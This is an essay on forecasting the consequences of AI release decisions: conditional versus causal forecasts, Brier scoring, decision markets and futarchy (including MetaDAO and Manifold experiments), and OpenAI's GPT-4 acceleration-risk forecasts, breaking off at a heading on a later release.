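# Forecasting the Consequences of High-Stakes AI Decisions

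## What a forecast must tell someone about to decide

Forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events and revising them as evidence comes in. People have long used it in finance, public health and climate policy, and it might help AI companies and governments with decisions they now face.

Suppose a company has just trained a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, and must decide whether to release it now or hold it back for six months of further testing. Its board worries most about a serious incident, which it defines as a frontier model, the company's own or a rival's, causing more than $100 million of damage within the next twelve months. The board needs two probabilities of such an incident, one if the company releases the model now and one if it delays. It needs the same pair for every other outcome it cares about, such as losing the market to a rival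 or depriving users of something useful for half a year. It also needs a reason to trust the numbers, because a 13% forecast from someone with a record over hundreds of questions deserves more weight than the same forecast from someone whose predictions nobody has checked.

The probabilities have to be numbers because words are too vague. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments shaped the field, said at a June panel that experts like to speak of "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), which hosted the panel, he said they do this because a well-known expert who gives a number gains little by being right and can lose standing by being wrong. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official on the same panel, wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human being responsible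 for what follows. That limit applies to the board as well. The probabilities don't settle how much risk is worth how much benefit.

### Baseline, conditional and causal forecasts

A **baseline forecast**, P(Y), is the probability of an outcome with no conditions. Here it is the chance of an incident in the next twelve months, whatever the company does. A **conditional forecast**, P(Y | X), is the probability of the outcome given that some event or action occurs, such as the chance of an incident in futures where the company turns out to have released. A **causal forecast**, P(Y | do(X)), is the probability of the outcome if someone imposes the action while everything before it stays the same. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a test of AI forecasting built on a strategy game, sorts its questions in the same way.

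Some decisions need only the baseline. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a good prediction of rain is enough to decide. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it changes the chance of rain, and even an accurate weather forecast doesn't contain that information. A company choosing how many engineers to keep on call for emergencies has an umbrella problem. Delaying a release is closer to the rain dance, because the delay is meant to lower the risk and the board has to know whether it would.

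Conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an incident if a company releases its model and the chance if it delays, can badly mislead someone choosing between the two. Suppose, as an invented example, that a rival may be about to launch its own model. A launch would raise the risk of an incident, because there would be two new models in the world and less time to test either. It would also put pressure on the company to release. The forecast for release would therefore partly reflect the risk from the rival's launch, not just the effect of the company's decision.

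| | Rival about to launch | No rival launch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this situation | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the company releases | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of an incident after release | 20% | 6% |
| Risk of an incident after delay | 16% | 2% |

In both columns release adds 4 percentage points of risk. Now put the question to an outside forecaster who knows every figure in the table but cannot tell which column the world is in. The two situations are equally likely, so four out of five releases happen with a rival about to launch, and four out of five delays happen without one. The correct conditional forecasts are therefore:

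- after release, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 6% = 17.2%
- after delay, 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 2% = 4.8%

The causal forecasts weight the columns by how likely each one is, because imposing a decision on the company does nothing to the rival's plans:

- if the company is made to release, 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 6% = 13%
- if the company is made to delay, 0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 2% = 9%

The conditional forecasts, 17.2% and 4.8%, differ by 12.4 points, while the causal ones differ by 4. The other 8.4 points come from the rival's launch, which adds 14 points of risk whatever the company does and is 60 points more common among releases than among delays (0.6 × 14 = 8.4). The conditional forecasts are correct, but they don't answer the board's intended question, which is how much its decision would change the risk.

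The difference is large enough to reverse the decision. Suppose an incident costs $1 billion on average and a six-month delay costs $60 million. A board that treats the conditional forecasts as estimates of the delay's effect will think the delay saves $124 million in expected damage, and will delay. But the delay actually saves only $40 million, which is less than it costs.

The baseline forecast in this example, 11%, is an average over how often the company releases and in what circumstances, so it is not the risk under either option. The same problem arises in medicine. *From algorithms to action*, a paper on cancer care, observes that models that predict a patient's outcome rely on the assumption that doctors will keep choosing treatments as they always have. That assumption no longer holds once doctors use the model's output to choose treatments.

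A hidden common cause of this kind, which statisticians call a confounder, can also make the riskier option look safer. Suppose the hidden factor is the company's own test results, which are equally likely to be clean or worrying. With clean results, the company releases nine times in ten, and the risk is 5% after release and 2% after delay. With worrying results, it releases one time in ten, and the risks are 25% and 15%. The conditional forecasts are then 7% after release and 13.7% after delay, so release looks safer, but choosing it over delay actually raises the risk from 8.5% to 15%. Outsiders who see a careful company release will correctly infer that the tests went well, but this inference doesn't help the company, which already knows its results.

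The economist Robin Hanson warned of this in 2013 about **decision markets**, which are sets of prediction markets, one for each option, whose prices someone uses to choose between the options. If the deciders know things that the traders do not, he wrote, prices come to reflect what the decision reveals about that hidden knowledge. The warning is quoted by Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay by a pseudonymous blogger who presses the point much harder and credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with first putting it in full generality. Dynomight's everyday example is vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps a little at most. Even so, Dynomight would like to see more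 conditional markets, read as one reads observational statistics: as evidence, with suspicion. That seems right. (Whether traders in a market that controls the decision have reason to bet their real beliefs is a further dispute, and it belongs with the markets themselves.)

A board can fix this by asking for a separate forecast for each situation, provided the forecaster has accounted for everything that influences both the choice and the outcome. If the company knows that a rival is about to launch, the board should ask for the risk after release and after delay *given the launch*, and it will get 20% and 16%, which differ by the right amount. *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series* (2024) states the requirement for a firm that sets ticket prices, where the influences include the cities of departure and arrival and the day of the trip. A pricing department has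 a fair chance of listing them all. For the release of a frontier model, the list would include the state of the race, private test results, regulators' mood and the chief executive's temper, and no one could be sure it was complete. More accuracy does not help either. *Everything Is Prediction* treats prediction as the foundation of machine learning, but states that no amount of it gets from p(y | x) to p(y | do(x)) without assumptions from outside.

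A question about a delay "at some point this year" can make delay look dangerous, because an incident in March may be the reason for a delay in April. Setting the decision for next week and counting only incidents after that date removes this problem, but not the one caused by the rival, who was there before the decision.

### Scoring a forecast

Trust in a forecaster has to come from a record of forecasts on questions that someone can settle. **Resolution** means settling a forecasting question once the outcome is known, using rules fixed in advance. "Will the release go badly?" cannot be resolved because it specifies no threshold, deadline or judge. A question that can be resolved is "Will a frontier model cause more than $100 million of damage by 7 October 2027, in the judgement of a named panel?"

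The usual measure of accuracy is the **Brier score**, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to the rival launching within a month, 20% to a regulator opening an inquiry and 10% to an incident. The rival launches, no inquiry opens, and there is an incident. The three scores are 0.3² = 0.09, 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.9² = 0.81, and the average is 0.313. Answering 50% to every question, which takes no knowledge, would have scored 0.25. Because a single surprise can raise the average this much, three questions are far too few to judge a forecaster by.

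The squaring gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is the event's own uncertainty, which the forecaster cannot change. The first term is zero only when f equals p, so stating p gives the lowest expected score.

Brier scores separate good forecasters from bad ones on events that happen fairly often, but they are almost no help in judging who is right about the rare disasters that a board may fear most. By the same formula, someone who says 0.1% about an event whose true probability is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, yet the expected penalty is only 0.009², or 0.000081, which is too small to detect over any realistic number of questions.

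**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It is necessary but far from sufficient. If one release in ten leads to an incident, a forecaster who says 10% before every release is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Tetlock names a second property, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that do not. Statisticians call this property resolution, a term also used for the settling of questions.

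The 10% in that example is a **base rate**, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The past releases used to calculate it are its **reference class**. Most good forecasts start from a base rate and adjust it. For frontier models, the forecast depends heavily on which reference class is chosen. All releases by all companies form a fairly large class, but most of those models were much weaker than the one now awaiting release, and there may be only two or three releases that closely resemble it.

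**Superforecasters** are people whose measured accuracy ranks among the best in forecasting tournaments. A newer source of forecasts is the **AI forecaster**, a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure, that outputs probabilities for future events. It can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon. Because developers don't want to wait a year to grade those answers, they often use **backtesting**, which tests the forecaster on questions whose answers are already known to the tester but should be unavailable to the forecaster. Answers can still leak in through the model's training text or a search result.

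### The option nobody sees

All of this scoring requires an observed outcome, but a decision between two options lets us observe the outcome of only one. If the company releases rather than delays, only the forecast for release can ever be scored.

Even in hindsight, the effect of a decision can be hard to measure. Australia's Commonwealth Bank said in July 2025 that it would replace 45 customer service jobs with an AI voice bot. Its staff union soon reported that calls were increasing, and in August the bank reversed the decision and conceded that it still needed those jobs. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on simulated bank call centres, opens with this case because even such a clear failure leaves the effect of the change unmeasured. Calls might have risen anyway, and nobody observed how long callers would have waited in those weeks under the old roster.

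A worse problem for the release decision is that ordinary scoring can favour the wrong forecaster. In the example of the company with the rival, suppose one forecaster gives the correct causal probabilities of an incident, 13% after release and 9% after delay, and another gives the conditional ones, 17.2% and 4.8%. Each forecast resolves only when the company takes that option. If the same situation came up many times, incidents would follow 17.2% of actual releases and 4.8% of actual delays. The second forecaster would therefore look perfectly calibrated, while the first would not and would have the worse Brier score. A board that chose its adviser by track record would choose the second forecaster, whose figures make delay look three times as valuable as it is.

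Choosing at random would fix this, as it does in medical trials, because the choice would no longer depend on the circumstances. But even if a company agreed to release models at random, it would take roughly 950 releases and 950 delays to tell a 13% risk from a 9% risk with reasonable confidence. Comparing choices is feasible in a simulation because researchers can copy it, which they can't do with real history. Lee and colleagues copy a saved game, change one thing and let the game run on, so that they can score forecasts against what happens in the altered world. Tests of this kind are the main evidence on whether AI systems can make causal forecasts at all.

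Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose the board hears that release carries a 13% risk of an incident within the year, delays, and sees no incident that year. Critics will call the warning a false alarm, but they have very little evidence for this, because the same forecast gave an 87% chance of a year without an incident even after release.

In the extreme case, no correct forecast exists. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a simplified epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing only if the published probability of many Covid cases is above one half. There are few cases with social distancing and many without it, so any probability the forecaster publishes is wrong. They call this the prophet's dilemma.

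Their solution is to forecast conditionally, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions stay true whatever the government believes or does. So the conditional form, despite its faults, lets a forecaster warn someone without being proved wrong when the warning succeeds. Boeken and colleagues set two conditions for this to work. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and the action and the outcome must not share a hidden cause. The rival in the example breaks the second condition. The first would fail if a published forecast of 13% frightened other companies into tightening their own safeguards. Boeken and colleagues also distinguish forecasts that are correct for options somebody might take from forecasts that are correct for options nobody will take, where no observation could ever show an error.

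### Whether anyone would listen

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that rapid AI progress is the greatest present source of existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, and that AI can also help people cope with it. The paper suggests that good AI assistants "could prevent catastrophic decisions" by helping people make sense of fast-moving events. Forecasts of new technologies and their strategic consequences would give people time to prepare, and an AI system with a strong public record might help rival parties agree on what to expect. Forethought wants people to speed up work on such tools by assembling data and building tests, instead of waiting for the market. A lead of a few months could mean that the protective tool arrives before the danger, and a group can start on its own, whereas slowing a dangerous technology may take everyone's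 consent. The argument rests on plausibility, since the paper offers no case of an AI forecast that averted a bad decision, and the benefits it describes depend on forecasts of unprecedented developments, where track records are thinnest.

The objection is that inaccuracy was never what limited the use of forecasts. In *Forecasting in Policymaking*, Spokojny (2022) describes a four-year tournament, run with the US Director of National Intelligence, in which trained forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. A later study of that tournament and a similar effort found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts. Spokojny proposes asking forecasters about each policy option and the status quo, which is close to what the board in the example needs. He admits that officials would resent the intrusion and that nobody has rigorously studied whether it improves decisions.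 Forethought partly acknowledges these problems, listing trust and institutional readiness among the things its tools would need.

In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, the head of a group that estimates catastrophic risks every week asks decision-makers to announce beforehand which decision a forecasting question will inform. He or she also suggests that funders commit money in advance, to be paid out when a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. The forecast would then release the money without anyone having to be persuaded at the time. But this would bring back the prophet's dilemma, because forecasters who expect the money to avert the disaster will lower their estimates, perhaps below the payout threshold. A funder can avoid this by tying the payment to the risk *if no money is paid*, though once the money is paid, nobody will find out whether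 that forecast was right.

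## Markets that price each option before a choice is made

A decision market would give the board a probability for each option at once, set by traders who lose money when they are wrong. Hanson first posted the idea on 25 April 1996. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) says it combines two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at gathering scattered information and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a particular decision. He calls government by such markets **futarchy**. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) proposes that voters say what they want, elected representatives oversee the measurement of national welfare, and speculators say which policies they expect to raise it.

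### How futarchy works

Applied to the board's choice between release and delay, the procedure has four steps.

1. The board settles on a measure of success, say a year without a serious incident. (A serious attempt would also have to count the model's benefits and the cost of falling behind a rival.)
2. It opens one market for each option. In the release market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if the company releases the model and the year passes without an incident. In the delay market, they trade the same contract for delay.
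3. When trading closes, the board adopts the option with the higher price.
4. The operator voids every trade on the other option and returns the money, because nobody will ever observe what that option would have led to. The contracts on the adopted option pay out a year later.

Suppose the release contract closes at 87 cents, the delay contract closes at 91, and the board decides to delay. Someone who bought the delay contract at 88 cents makes 12 cents if the year is quiet and loses 88 if it isn't. Someone who bought the release contract at 80 cents gets the 80 cents back.

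These markets are attractive because anyone who knows better than the current price should be able to make money by trading, whatever their rank or reputation, and so move the price towards the truth. Ordinary prediction markets, where every bet eventually settles, work roughly like this. But markets that price each option void the bets on options that aren't chosen, which changes traders' incentives.

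### A trader who gains by lying

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a market's owner always takes the highest-priced option, no method of scoring forecasts makes honest reporting the best strategy for every trader. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the proof and found a remedy in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. They study markets in which each trader replaces the current probability with a new one and earns the improvement in score. Under the Brier score, a trader who moves the probability from f to g can expect to earn (f − p)² − (g − p)², where p is the true probability.

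In a hypothetical example of the problem, a trader who knows the true probabilities arrives last and finds option A priced correctly and option B priced too low.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of success | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Price when the trader arrives | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Price after an honest report | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Price after a false report | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Correcting B's price from 0.30 to 0.50 is worth (0.30 − 0.50)² = 0.04 to the trader, but only if the decision maker adopts B. If the trader reports honestly, A still has the higher price, at 0.80, so the decision maker adopts A and voids the market on B. The trader earns nothing because A's price was already right. If the trader also pushes A's price down to 0.49, the decision maker adopts B and the trader collects the 0.04. The false report on A would have lost the trader (0.80 − 0.49)² = 0.0961, but the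 market on A is now void. The decision maker gets a 50% chance of success instead of 80%.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a case that should worry an AI company more. A firm is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths, but an expert knows that solar's real chance is only one-third. If the expert reports this, the firm chooses wind, the solar market is void, and the expert earns nothing for the warning. If the expert also lies that wind has no chance of a profit, the firm invests in solar and the expert can expect to gain 2/9 of a point under the paper's scoring rule. Similarly, when a board is choosing between releasing an AI model and delaying it, an engineer who discovers that the model is more dangerous than everybody believes cannot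 earn anything by telling the market, because the news leads the board to delay and the release market is void.

Both examples depend on the liar trading last. If anyone could trade afterwards, they would raise A's price from 0.49 back to 0.80, which would make A the choice again and earn them 0.0961. Basing the decision on the average price over several days instead of the closing price therefore gives some protection, because it makes the lie about A harder to sustain, but it doesn't help pay the engineer.

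### Leaving part of the choice to chance

The remedy that Chen and colleagues found is to give every option some chance of adoption and to divide each trader's score by that chance. Suppose the decision maker commits to taking the highest-priced option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. After the false report, B has the 0.9 and A has the 0.1, so the trader can expect

0.9 × (0.04 / 0.9) − 0.1 × (0.0961 / 0.1) = 0.04 − 0.0961 = −0.056.

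The honest report now earns 0.04 on average, because the decision maker has a one in ten chance of taking B, and the trader's score is then multiplied by ten. The multiplier always offsets the probability that an option is chosen, so traders gain nothing by influencing the decision. The engineer also gets paid on average, because there is some chance that the company releases the model despite the warning, and the score for the warning is then multiplied by a large factor.

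Chen and colleagues also prove that honest reporting is always each trader's best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the decision maker is certain not to take an option, no one will observe its outcome, so traders' payments cannot depend on whether their forecasts for it were right.

A smaller chance of choosing an option means a larger multiplier, so the decision maker may have to pay more. If the worst-case payment on an option is $10,000 before weighting and the board has set aside $1 million, it must give that option at least a 1% chance. For a chance of one in a million, it would have to set aside $10 billion. Traders also need a lot of money, since their losses grow by the same factor. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, design a version with the same expected payoffs in which people buy and sell securities, as they do on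 an ordinary exchange. This makes trading easier, but the decision maker still has to randomise.

Hanson's blog post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a simpler lottery. A government commits to rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change a policy or keep it. Traders bet on what will follow from each policy if the dice and coin choose it. In the other 35 cases out of 36, the government makes the decision itself and can read those prices first. No trader can affect the dice, so none has a reason to lie about either policy. However, a bet on a given policy takes effect only one time in 72.

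An AI company or a government might accept such a lottery for choices where the expected cost is small. In the earlier example with the rival, release adds $40 million of expected damage and delay costs $60 million. The wrong choice therefore costs $20 million more than the right one, and a 1-in-72 chance of making it has an expected cost of about $280,000. A company could reasonably pay that to learn which of two rollout plans is safer, if it would be comfortable defending either plan in public.

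It is much harder to imagine a board obeying the lottery when an option looks dangerous. Suppose the prices imply a 30% risk of a serious incident after release, and the lottery selects release. The board would have to go ahead, then explain to anyone harmed that it had promised to obey the lottery. Chen and colleagues call a much milder commitment, a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower of two developers, "simply not credible behavior". If traders expect the board to break its promise, they have the same incentives as in a market without a lottery. Doctors accept random assignment in a medical trial while they don't know which treatment is better, but a decision market is supposed to show which option is better before the lottery is held. The board could exclude dangerous options from the lottery, but it would then have no assurance of honest prices for the options whose prices it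 most wants to know.

The 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues describes an alternative that involves no randomness, in which the decision maker asks a single expert which option to take. In the example above, an expert who receives a fixed bonus if the adopted option succeeds will recommend A, because a 0.80 chance of the bonus is better than a 0.50 chance. The board gets honest advice, but it loses the pooled knowledge of many traders and has no probabilities to weigh against other considerations.

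### What a decision reveals

Dynomight's objection would apply even if nobody lied. A conditional price reflects what a decision reveals as well as what it causes, which is the confounding described earlier. In the Tesla example from *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, dismissing Elon Musk would raise the share price, but the price conditional on his dismissal can still be low, because the dismissal would suggest that the chair of the board hates him and might wreck the company to hurt him.

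Dynomight argues that a market can still favour the worse option when prices alone determine the choice and the chair's motives cannot affect it. In Dynomight's example, a market organiser will flip whichever of two coins has the higher-priced contract at closing time. That coin's contracts pay $1 for heads, and trades on the other coin are void. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads, so A is the slightly better choice. But suppose traders expect to learn which side that is before the market closes. Someone who buys B at 90 cents makes 10 cents if it always lands heads. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A instead, and the buyer gets the 90 cents back. B is therefore a good purchase at any price below $1, while A is worth only 60 cents.

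Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold, ran this as a real market. The site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, reports that coin B soon rose to 90%. It describes the set-up as artificial, because traders knew the exact odds and knew that the truth about one option would come out before the decision. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real fault in elected government that few people take as proof that elections don't work.

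A commenter on Dynomight's essay objected that such errors need not mislead the decision-maker. In a market on cancer treatments, "cut off the left leg" might trade above its real value because buyers expect a refund unless later scans favour amputation. But they would sell if the price rose so high that amputation might be chosen even without favourable scans. On this view, the highest price still identifies the best option, and only the prices of the losing options are unreliable.

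In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson concedes that the coin market produces a biased price and says he has discussed the cause since 1999. The bias arises when someone makes the decision using information that came out after traders set the price. His advice is "Don't do that." Dynomight accepts that Bailey's prices were right by the time the market closed, since everyone then knew what coin B was.

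Dynomight has a second version of the game in which the error lasts until the close. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1-in-30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. Half the time, therefore, the market closes first. The organiser flips B, if it has the higher price, and a B contract is worth 59 cents on average. The other half of the time the revelation comes first, and the contract either pays $1, with probability 0.59, or returns its price U. The fair price satisfies

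U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41 × U),

so U is about 74 cents. B beats A's 60 cents and the organiser flips the worse coin, contrary to what the commenter expected. The loss here is a single percentage point, but the same equation has B beating A even if B's chance of being the heads coin is as low as 43%. It also counts against closing a market at a random moment, which would otherwise be a good defence against last-minute lies.

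Hanson agrees that this price is biased too, and thinks that real decision makers can avoid the situation. He suggests three precautions besides the lottery:

- let people who have the decision maker's information trade
- announce the decision just before making it, so that traders need not fear that new facts will affect it
- where the timing is uncertain, hold a fresh market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options

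The problem is likely to be common when a company is deciding whether to release a frontier model, because test results keep arriving. Traders know that bad results would bring a delay and a refund, so the more the tests have yet to reveal, the safer a release looks. Hanson's third precaution suits this case quite well, since the board could hold a market each week on releasing now or waiting another week. Letting insiders trade is more awkward, because it would let rivals infer confidential test results from the price, and a director who had bet on release would have a reason to vote for it.

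Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix the market if low prices cancel the bets. Two traders may agree about every situation in which the bets stand but disagree about how the option would turn out when the bets are cancelled. They expect the same payouts, so they will make the same bids even though they disagree about how good the option is. Chen and colleagues use much the same reasoning to reach their requirement that every option have some chance of being chosen.

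In the comments, Dynomight asked whether Hanson claims that prices converge on the causal forecast. Hanson replied that they converge on whichever conditional estimate is most profitable, and that a decision maker should use the same one, but he did not say which kind it is. *Decision Selection Bias* is more definite, stating that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. So the remaining disagreement is mostly about how often a decision maker can rule out such information. For a company that has private test results and is watching its competitors, Dynomight's suspicion seems the safer starting point.

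### Organisations that use these markets

Hanson says he has struggled to find organisations willing to try decision markets, because their internal decisions are usually political. The main exception is in cryptocurrency. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that holds money in common and runs on rules written in software, and its token holders can usually vote on decisions. MetaDAO, founded on the Solana network, replaces these votes with markets and sells the system to other DAOs.

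MetaDAO measures success by the price of its own token. When someone makes a proposal, traders buy and sell the token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market for some days or weeks. According to Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy*, the software carries out the proposal if the average price in the pass market is at least 3% above the average in the fail market. In 2024, traders had to decide whether MetaDAO should raise money (CoinDesk, 2024). They priced its token, META, at $435 if the proposal passed and $386 if it failed, a difference of 13%, so the proposal passed and the fundraising went ahead. Traders have also approved a proposal to destroy some of MetaDAO's tokens, against its team's wishes. A related fund, mtnCapital, shut down and refunded its investors after traders in its market approved.

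The sums traded in these markets are small. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counts 62 decisions in nine DAOs since November 2023. From May 2024 to early 2025, participants made 10,318 trades averaging $219, for a total of $2.26 million, or about $54,000 per decision. Sanctum, one of the larger users, attracted 1,648 participants over four decisions, though many may have been hoping for a token giveaway. Galaxy's more recent *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reports that decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 DAOs.

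These markets show that an organisation can run on futarchy for years, but they provide much less evidence about whether it decides well. Nobody can check the $386 price, because the proposal passed. META's later price doesn't show whether $435 was right, because the rest of the crypto market also affected it.

The evidence on manipulation is also thin. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* reports that a trader, Ben Hawkins, proposed to buy $50,000 of META below the market price, then put about $250,000 into getting the proposal passed, much of it to raise the pass price. Other traders bet against him and the proposal failed. MetaDAO's founders rightly call this a success, but if the system voids trades in the losing market, Hawkins should have got back what he spent there, so a failed attack costs little and the attacker can try again. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*,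 a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes several ways to raise the pass price without creating matching value for token holders, and concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals. Hanson has a modest stake in the experiment, since Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* records that MetaDAO engaged him as an adviser for 20.9 META over two years, worth about $9,000 at a price of $435.

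Manifold's users tried a more playful test, a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors against a player called Tumbles. In each round they opened a market on each of the three moves, played the move with the highest price and voided the other two markets. Tumbles committed to his move before betting opened and could bet during part of the round. The market won 4–3, which is encouraging given his advantage, but random moves would win such a match half the time.

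There seem to be hardly any conditional markets on AI policy or AI companies' decisions, and none with enough trading and a clear enough resolution to learn from. No AI company or government is known to have used one to decide on a release or a restriction. Betting sites have little reason to offer them because they must refund bets if the condition isn't met, and such questions attract fewer customers than sport.

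An AI company would also find success harder to measure than MetaDAO does. If it were listed, it could use its share price, but after an incident that price would fall only as much as investors expected the company itself to suffer. To count harm to everyone else, the board would need a contract like the one on a year without incidents, and traders willing to leave their money in it for the year. A trader who thinks a contract priced at 87 cents is worth 91 can expect to make 4.6% if the bet stands, but a savings account may pay 4%, according to Manifold's newsletter. Unless the market pays interest on deposits, few people would bother to correct an error of 4 points, which is as large as the decision's entire effect in the example with the rival.

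## Forecasts in decisions to release a model, from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

A company can get forecasts about a release by hiring good forecasters instead of running a prediction market, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The results take up one paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which sets out the model's risks and what the company did about them.

### What OpenAI asked before GPT-4

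OpenAI feared that releasing GPT-4 would intensify the race between AI companies. It used the term **acceleration risk** for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more powerful AI systems sooner. It recruited forecasters to predict how changing the launch date, the publicity and the way it sold access would affect "concrete indicators" of this risk. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by a further six months and launching GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 in 2020.

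OpenAI was right to ask what would follow if it changed one feature of the launch, because a board needs this kind of causal forecast. It also picked its forecasters for their measured record in forecasting competitions, not for their standing in the field. But competitors mostly predict what will happen, not what would happen under another plan, so a strong record in competitions is weaker evidence of skill at causal forecasting.

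The published answer is much less useful. OpenAI left out the questions, the probabilities, the number of forecasters and any scores, so readers can learn only the direction of the predicted effect. Suppose one question asked for the chance that a rival would launch a comparable model within a year, after less than three months of safety testing. Some forecasters might have thought that a delay would cut this chance from 60% to 59%, and others that it would cut it to 30%. Both groups would have predicted less acceleration, but a cut of one percentage point would hardly justify keeping a useful product from the public for six months, while a cut of 30 points might. The summary also combines three harms that could respond differently, since a delay could postpone more powerful systems without improving rivals' safety standards.

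OpenAI released GPT-4 without the further delay. It doubted that a quiet launch would help, because it had learned from recent releases that low-key publicity may achieve little when a new capability is easy for people to use. It gave no reason for rejecting the delay, though it may have considered the forecasts and judged the effect small or the benefits of release greater. It wrote that worry about acceleration was one reason for the months of safety work it had already done, and it called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental". The dates for any forecasts about the launch it chose have probably passed, so anyone could score them if OpenAI published them.

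Copies of the card differ on how long that safety work took. Readers quoted one version as giving eight months, but the copy on OpenAI's website gives six and adds in a footnote that some of the work began earlier. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and OpenAI's launch page also give six months, and a later OpenAI statement gives "more than 6 months". GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release, so the eight-month figure probably counts every calendar month from August to March. The forecasters were considering a delay beyond this safety work, which would have moved the release to about September 2023.

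### The launch of ChatGPT

AI companies were already racing when GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Fortune (2023) described the model as an update to the technology behind ChatGPT, and its release as part of an "increasingly heated and fast-moving competition". OpenAI had launched ChatGPT with little fanfare on 30 November 2022, as a "research preview", and it became an enormous success. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4 that OpenAI's other customers were already using, so the launch may hardly have seemed like a decision about risk. ChatGPT is the recent release that best fits OpenAI's remark about quiet launches, though the remark doesn't name it.

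OpenAI describes the forecasters' questions as being about GPT-4. It doesn't say whether it asked anyone about ChatGPT, or when it consulted the forecasters. The date matters because forecasters who answered in the autumn of 2022 would have been predicting GPT-4's effect on a fairly calm industry, whereas by February 2023 rivals were in a hurry. A delay might then have had a smaller effect, or even the opposite one if a rival had used the six months to launch first.

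If nobody asked about ChatGPT, the exercise missed the release that probably did most to speed up the race, however skilled the forecasters were. A company that commissions forecasts only for its most powerful models will miss releases like ChatGPT, which was a new, free and simple way to use an older model. One easy precaution would be to show forecasters the whole list of planned launches and ask which is most likely to change what rivals do.

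### Thresholds in company rules

Since 2023, AI companies have increasingly based release decisions on written rules. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy that year. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies are meant to keep the risks of a company's models at an acceptable level. Companies usually do this by setting capability thresholds. If tests show that a model can do certain dangerous things, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

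Every threshold relies on an unstated forecast. The people who set it must judge that models below it will do tolerably little harm with ordinary safeguards and that models above it might do much more. They make this judgement about models that don't exist yet, and they don't have to put a number on it. The advantage of a threshold is that a company can test a model against it in days. A forecast about the next year takes a year to resolve, and nobody can build up a track record of forecasting catastrophes.

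One of OpenAI's commitments explicitly depends on a forecast. In its Charter, the company promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". No test of a model can establish that probability, and OpenAI did not say whose forecast would count, because it planned to settle the details case by case.

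### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

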